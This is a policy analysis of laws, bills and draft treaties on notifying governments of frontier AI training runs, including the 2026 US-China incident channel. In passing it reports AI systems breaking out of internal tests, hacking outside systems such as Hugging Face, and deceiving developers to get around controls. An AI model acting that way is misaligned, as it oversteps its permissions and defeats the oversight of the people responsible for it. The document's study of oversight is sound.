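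SB 53's definition of an incident looks too narrow. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or injury. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by his office, describes a 2026 case in which an AI system broke out of an internal test and compromised another company's working systems. If nobody was hurt, the developer may have had no duty to tell California. The developer would have had to report the case if the model had also deceived it to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

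Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. It is unclear whether SB 53 prompted any of these disclosures.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, though they don't have to register individual runs. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

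Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it adds an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could discover an incident the company had not disclosed, or a model its safety framework did not cover. But a yearly audit could easily come six months after a training run ended.

All three states require developers to publish a safety framework. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS, a consensus is forming around this approach even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Leading companies had already promised such frameworks voluntarily, which probably helps. A legal duty to publish one changes their behaviour less than a duty to disclose a confidential training plan would.

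Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The restriction would apply at the training stage, but only to OpenAI.

### The accord of 29 September

By autumn 2026, the White House was relying on voluntary promises. On 29 September, after a month of reports about AI agents breaking into outside systems, President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. He had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and independent external auditors, and an independent committee would review the auditors' findings.

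The commitments that Lau and colleagues list do not include notice of training runs. An auditor might learn about a planned run while examining a company's controls, but would have to rely on the company for access. The accord also lacks the force of a statute.

Trump had also announced an "AI Force" to guide AI development. This appears to be the body now called the SI Force, for "super intelligence". According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire their external safety auditors. The deadline is for signing a contract, so the auditors' first findings will come later.

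In August 2026 the government also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published it. The public therefore cannot tell whether companies are telling the government about planned runs under the framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has been slower than the states. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that passed committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

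The first of the three main bills began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which appeared in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden some state laws for three years. The law firm DLA Piper thought these could include all three state laws on frontier developers, according to its *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, companies would have faced federal duties much like California's. A developer would have had to publish a report on a new model before or at its release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

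Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The July text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), comes closer than any state law to requiring a filing before training, because it would bar a large frontier developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model until it had filed a disclosure statement with the Commerce Department.

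The statement would cover only the company, giving its names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer would renew it every year, or sooner if the ownership of a model or any of those details changed. The developer could then train any number of models without reporting individual runs.

A company might finish its first large run before registering. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, so a company still planning its first run doesn't qualify. Once it starts training, it has at least 90 days to file its statement. If it began a 66-day run on 1 May, the run would end on 5 July and the statement would be due no earlier than 30 July. The lapsed federal rule avoided this problem by covering companies that showed an intent to train.

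The penalty for failing to register is also small, at $10,000 a day. For a 90-day training run costing $420 million, that comes to $900,000, or about 0.2% of the run's cost. The maximum penalty for most other failures to report is $1 million a day.

To count as a large developer under the bill, a company must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. A startup that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million would meet this definition but not California's. A startup with the same spending but no revenue would meet neither definition.

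Commerce would review these amounts and the 10²⁶ compute threshold at least every two years but could only raise them. It would also need the power to lower the compute threshold as training methods improve.

The July bill has several improvements on California's reports:

- Companies would report incidents within 72 hours instead of the 15 days in the June draft, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out.
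- Any loss of control over a frontier model would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody.
- Companies would still send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, but could change the schedule only with Commerce's agreement.
- The largest companies would have to hire a licensed outside organisation, which would report to Commerce at least every six months and would examine internal use too.

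The June draft left out models that deceive their developers, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). The July text counts such deception as an incident if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The government could also suspend a model's development or release, according to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. But officials can suspend a training run only if they know about it, and none of the bill's routine reports would have to include advance notice of one.

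### MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December there were two stronger bills, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who examines the models | What happens before release | Notice of a training run |
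|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard, but the government can block a dangerous model | None in the July text's reporting rules; companies register |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | The government must approve the model | None described |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Evaluators test the model before anyone uses it, even within the company | None described, but officials could limit the inputs to development |

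Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would similarly have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

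Requiring approval before release gives officials strong control over models that companies want to sell, but none over models that companies train and do not release. A group of advocacy organisations raised this problem in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter called for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

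The SAFE AI Act is sponsored by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. According to Hashim and colleagues, the later draft of the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would probably see a large run being prepared, even if the company did not have to file a notice.

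The draft would also let CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Training compute is an obvious input, so CAISI could presumably limit the size of a run, and would then need to know the planned compute in advance. If Congress passes the bill, companies may therefore have to notify CAISI of each run in practice, even without a separate section requiring it.

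The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times as large by then.

### Reporting how AI builds AI

Some newer proposals would have companies report on their research process, because AI systems do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. In October 2026, ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

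The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides introduced with the Republican Pat Harrigan, shows what such a report might contain. Federal evaluators could ask a developer for its own figures on AI-driven development, including an estimate of how much work AI had completed without human review and how the company calculated it. Evaluators would also test whether a new model could do AI research by itself. They could request these figures only from companies that have testing agreements with the government, so a company might avoid the requests by not signing one.

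Officials could use figures like these to detect a change that compute thresholds miss. If AI agents start designing better training methods, a company's models could improve quickly without any one run becoming larger. But the figures are easy to manipulate. A company could count an engineer's glance at 500 lines of code as human review, and two companies with the same practices could report very different percentages. The government would have to define the terms before it could compare companies' figures.

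On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced a package of bills that goes beyond reporting. It includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). To enforce a moratorium, the state would need to know what companies do with their internal models, but the current quarterly summaries describe this only in terms of risk.

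### China and South Korea

China requires companies to assess the safety of certain AI services and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before they offer the services to the public. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply this requirement to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots.

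A 2024 technical standard indicates what the regulator looks for. It lists 31 risks, nearly all about content, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Companies check samples of their training data, test the model's answers, and test whether it refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer.

The Chinese system examines training data more closely than the American state laws do, but only when a company wants to launch a service. It has no compute threshold, and the rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a very large model for its own research, or for customers abroad, without filing anything under these rules.

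South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. If the cumulative compute used to train a system reaches 10²⁶ FLOP and the system meets further criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must submit the results of both duties to the science ministry. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local agent, who can file on their behalf.

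This duty can begin before release, so it is somewhat broader than the Chinese filing. But a developer reports what it has done about risks, and the Act doesn't require it to announce a planned run. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### When officials would first hear

The run decided on 20 April, which uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP between 1 May and 5 July, shows how much the timing differs. Suppose the company starts using the model internally on 15 July, sends its summaries of internal use on the first day of each quarter, and releases the model on 1 November.

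| Rule | First document or test that concerns this model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol | By 30 April |
| EU duty to notify | Notice of estimated compute | By 4 May |
| South Korea | Results of safety measures | Some time after 25 June, when the run passes 10²⁶ |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Tests by government evaluators | Before 15 July |
| California | Summary of risks from internal use | 1 October |
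| FRONTIER (July text) | Summary of risks from internal use | 1 October |
| MONITOR (bill) | Request for approval | Before 1 November |
| China | Filing for a public service | Before 1 November |

Only the first two would help officials protect the cluster or prepare tests while the model is still in training. California would learn of the training run almost three months after it ended, and the summary might not name the model.

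The EU expects a notice only from providers that intend to put a model on the market, and MONITOR and the Chinese rules apply when a company wants to offer a model to others. If the company decides from the outset never to release the model, California would still get its summary on 1 October, and another every three months for as long as the company used the model. This is a strong argument for reports on developers if a government is worried about AI that speeds up AI research inside a company.

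Such reports are also less affected by changes in training methods. The company might improve the model after release through many small rounds of reinforcement learning, or through better software written by its AI agents. No single step would necessarily trigger a notice of a training run, but the company would still have to assess the risks of using the improved model.

This advantage is limited because the American laws still rely on a compute threshold, and a small distilled model could stay below it. Regulating the company as a whole, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would close this gap, but no American state has gone that far.

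Reports on developers also depend heavily on the companies' own judgement, because each developer decides how serious a risk is and then summarises its decision. The planned size and dates of a training run require less judgement to report, and officials can compare them with the company's chips and electricity use.

A state could get much of the benefit of both by adding to the quarterly summary a list of the large runs that the company plans to start in the next six months. Each entry would need only the estimated compute, dates and location. California already has a confidential channel for the summaries, although the legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to require the list. As with the quarterly federal proposal, the company would need to report separately any run it decided on between summaries.

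## Draft treaties and the US-China channel, 2024 to 2026

The best-known draft treaty on AI would require permission for training runs ten thousand times smaller than those California's law covers, and would ban frontier runs. No government has adopted it or anything like it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a much narrower plan for a series of talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

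### Article IV of MIRI's draft

MIRI has published two versions of its draft treaty, one on the website If Anyone Builds It and one in a longer paper. In both, Article IV would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) and require governments to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts.

Suppose a company in a member state plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100 chips about two weeks. Under the website version, the process would be:

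1. The company's government sends all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency.
2. Agency staff examine the training data under supervision, with a log of what they open. The agency can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access.
3. The run can go ahead after 30 days unless the agency refuses it or extends the review.
4. During training, the agency can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause.
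5. Afterwards, the agency can test the finished model, partly to decide whether the thresholds need to change.

The agency must keep the report secret unless it concludes that the run violates the treaty. If it does, it gives all member states enough information to judge for themselves.

In this example the wait is twice as long as the run. A council of 15 states could shorten it by voting, with a two-thirds majority, to presume approval for some kinds of work, such as medical models. The same majority could allow such work above 10²⁴ FLOP. In an emergency the agency's head could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

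*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give the United States and China far more control. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing. Silence would no longer count as approval, and Article IV sets no deadline for an answer. The report would have to include all the training data as well as the code, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body would share what it learned with the American and Chinese governments.

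Either the United States or China could therefore block a medium-sized run anywhere in the coalition, including in the other country, by not signing. That probably makes the paper's version easier for them to accept, since neither has a veto on the website version's council. Other countries would have good reason to prefer the website version. MIRI seems to have hesitated over this point, because one version of its commentary describes these runs as needing "reporting but not approval".

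### Where other drafts set the limit

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, compares MIRI's thresholds with those of three other proposals: *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table applies each proposal's thresholds to the run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 53,000 H100 chips.

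| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban starts at | Maximum computing speed | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | None | Banned |
| *Building the Pause Button* | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Banned |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Small enough for a licence, but the cluster is too fast |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Needs a licence |

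The two bans with higher thresholds would allow today's frontier models, but not for long. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, a developer that uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP now will reach 10²⁷ in about 16 months. The speed limits could restrict developers sooner. If the limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to training clusters, it allows about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need almost a year for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about eight years to reach 10²⁷.

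Authors also revise these figures. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a treaty that Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 set its threshold at 10²¹ FLOP. Licensing in *A Narrow Path* starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty. Developers training models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of government safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A large run would be legal unless the auditors found a reason to stop it, whereas MIRI would ban it because of its size.

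This would be easier for governments to accept, but it depends heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues concede that testing is immature, and quote the UK's AI institute as saying that tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe, while Righetti wants tests clear enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. Inconclusive results would therefore stop a run under the first approach but not the second. Auditors also need at least a partly trained model to test, and MIRI uses compute limits mainly because it thinks that may be too late.

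### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the enforcement measures from eight proposals into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. They asked whether the measures for each task would still work as the computing needed for a violation fell.

They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable. Inspectors can monitor each known chip and, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole site, and only a handful of companies make the parts for advanced AI chips. Finding hidden chips would become impractical first. Two of the eight proposals, *Building the Pause Button* and *Keep the Future Human*, list no measures for it.

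Large data centres are easier to spot than small ones, mostly because of their cooling. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

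The next table combines their estimates with MIRI's assumption that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in an 8-bit format.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Can outsiders find them? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Probably, even if the owner hides them | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless the owner hides them | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
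| 1,000 | Often not | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | Rarely | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP therefore looks enforceable against anyone who can't hide tens of thousands of chips, but a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP does not, because 1,000 hidden chips could exceed that limit in less than two weeks. The table also shows that a pause order could do little against a frontier cluster, which would pass MIRI's limit in an afternoon.

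These estimates are rough. The figure of 10,000 chips is based on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it may be impossible to trace, from public information, who owns perhaps a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

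Lower limits are harder to enforce, but higher ones may permit a dangerous model. In its post on thresholds, MIRI accepts that its rule on small clusters, which covers anything above 16 H100s, probably can't be monitored reliably. It hopes that whistleblowers, inspections and a ban on research into better training methods will make up for this.

### Objections to MIRI's draft

Many people will object that the limit is far too low, since by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and reaching that level costs only about a million dollars. MIRI defends the low limit as a precaution, because nobody knows at what level training becomes dangerous. The treaty would keep AI near its present level, and people could continue to use existing models.

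MIRI also expects better methods to let developers train more capable models with 10²⁴ FLOP before any treaty takes effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer in December 2026 could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, which is slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1. This is a good argument against a generous limit, but it also means that MIRI's own limit, a choice it calls a gamble, gets riskier with every year of delay.

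The lower threshold, for reporting, creates a different problem, because universities and small companies could easily exceed it and the agency would have to review all the code for every such run. Reaching 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week, and renting them for that long costs only about $5,600 at $2 per chip-hour. MIRI says that hobbyists won't cross the threshold by accident, but it bases this on the cost of buying the chips, around $500,000. Hundreds of models already exceed 10²³ FLOP, and there must be many more between 10²² and 10²³.

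An overworked agency would have to let runs proceed without reviewing them or keep extending its deadline under the website version, while under the paper's version the runs would wait until they were reviewed. The approved list of techniques should make each review quicker, since inspectors would mainly look for techniques that aren't on it. Exempting whole categories of harmless work would help more.

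MIRI acknowledges that verification could leak secrets. Under its proposal, inspectors could read code and data on site but could not take away data or storage devices. The research ban would also help, because a permitted run should contain no new methods worth stealing. But inspectors could still remember what they read, and older methods can be trade secrets. A French or Indian developer would have to show its code to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

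The hardest objection is that some countries may refuse to join. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. Its draft offers members security and access to AI for permitted uses, and denies chips to everyone else. MIRI concedes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. If they failed here too, members could sabotage or bomb a project as a last resort. Members would promise not to retaliate against each other for such attacks, but that promise would not bind a country outside the treaty.

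None of this works if the United States or China refuses to sign. MIRI accepts that neither government is worried enough to do so, and presents the draft as something to have ready if that changes.

### What the United States and China agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not set one up. On 20 September, after meeting Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

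*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit in Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead described the commitments in short passages of its own summary, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House said the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two commitments.

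None of these passages mentions training runs, compute or advance notice, and none defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The White House promised another session of the dialogue by November, and the Chinese government promised one in November. Neither government appears to have published an account of such a session. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for US-China coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

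The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement he described is not about how companies train AI.

### From incidents to training runs

An incident channel mainly helps the country that sends the message. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If agents from an American company did the same to a Chinese bank, the US government would want to tell Beijing quickly that it hadn't ordered an attack. Giving notice of a missile launch also helps the sender avoid a dangerous misunderstanding, but giving notice of a training run mostly doesn't.

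Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the incident channel doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first. The channel needs named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Notices of training runs could go to the same contacts, but the governments would need a compute threshold and a shared definition of a run instead of a scale of incidents. They would also have to report on a schedule rather than only in a crisis.

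The US and Chinese governments would also need information about planned training runs. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the incident channel, and this gap would matter even more for training runs, because companies plan them. Neither country's national law requires developers to report a planned run, so both governments would first have to change their own rules or persuade companies to volunteer the information.

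Even a good channel can go unused. After US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks both countries could easily set up the new system but doubts it would slow their competition.

MIRI's paper describes how talks could lead to a treaty, in what it calls a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The two governments would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI and limited reports on their chips. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials and confidentially describe their most important AI systems each year, including the systems' purpose, capabilities and hardware. They would also notify each other of training runs above an agreed threshold. After these steps, they would negotiate a ban and test ways to verify it.

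The September agreement covers the channel and little else on that list. Trump's objection to global rules needn't prevent the next step, since an exchange of notices between two countries wouldn't bind any others or stop any training. Distrust may be a bigger obstacle. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of stealing the output of American models, and China denied it. Chinese officials could reasonably fear that the United States would use their notices to decide which companies to cut off from chips.

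An incident during training is probably the easiest place to begin. If a model escaped its developer's control during a run, a government that reported this would reveal that the run existed. The other government would ask how large the model was, where it was running and whether training had stopped. The two sides could agree now that any report of such an incident must answer those questions.
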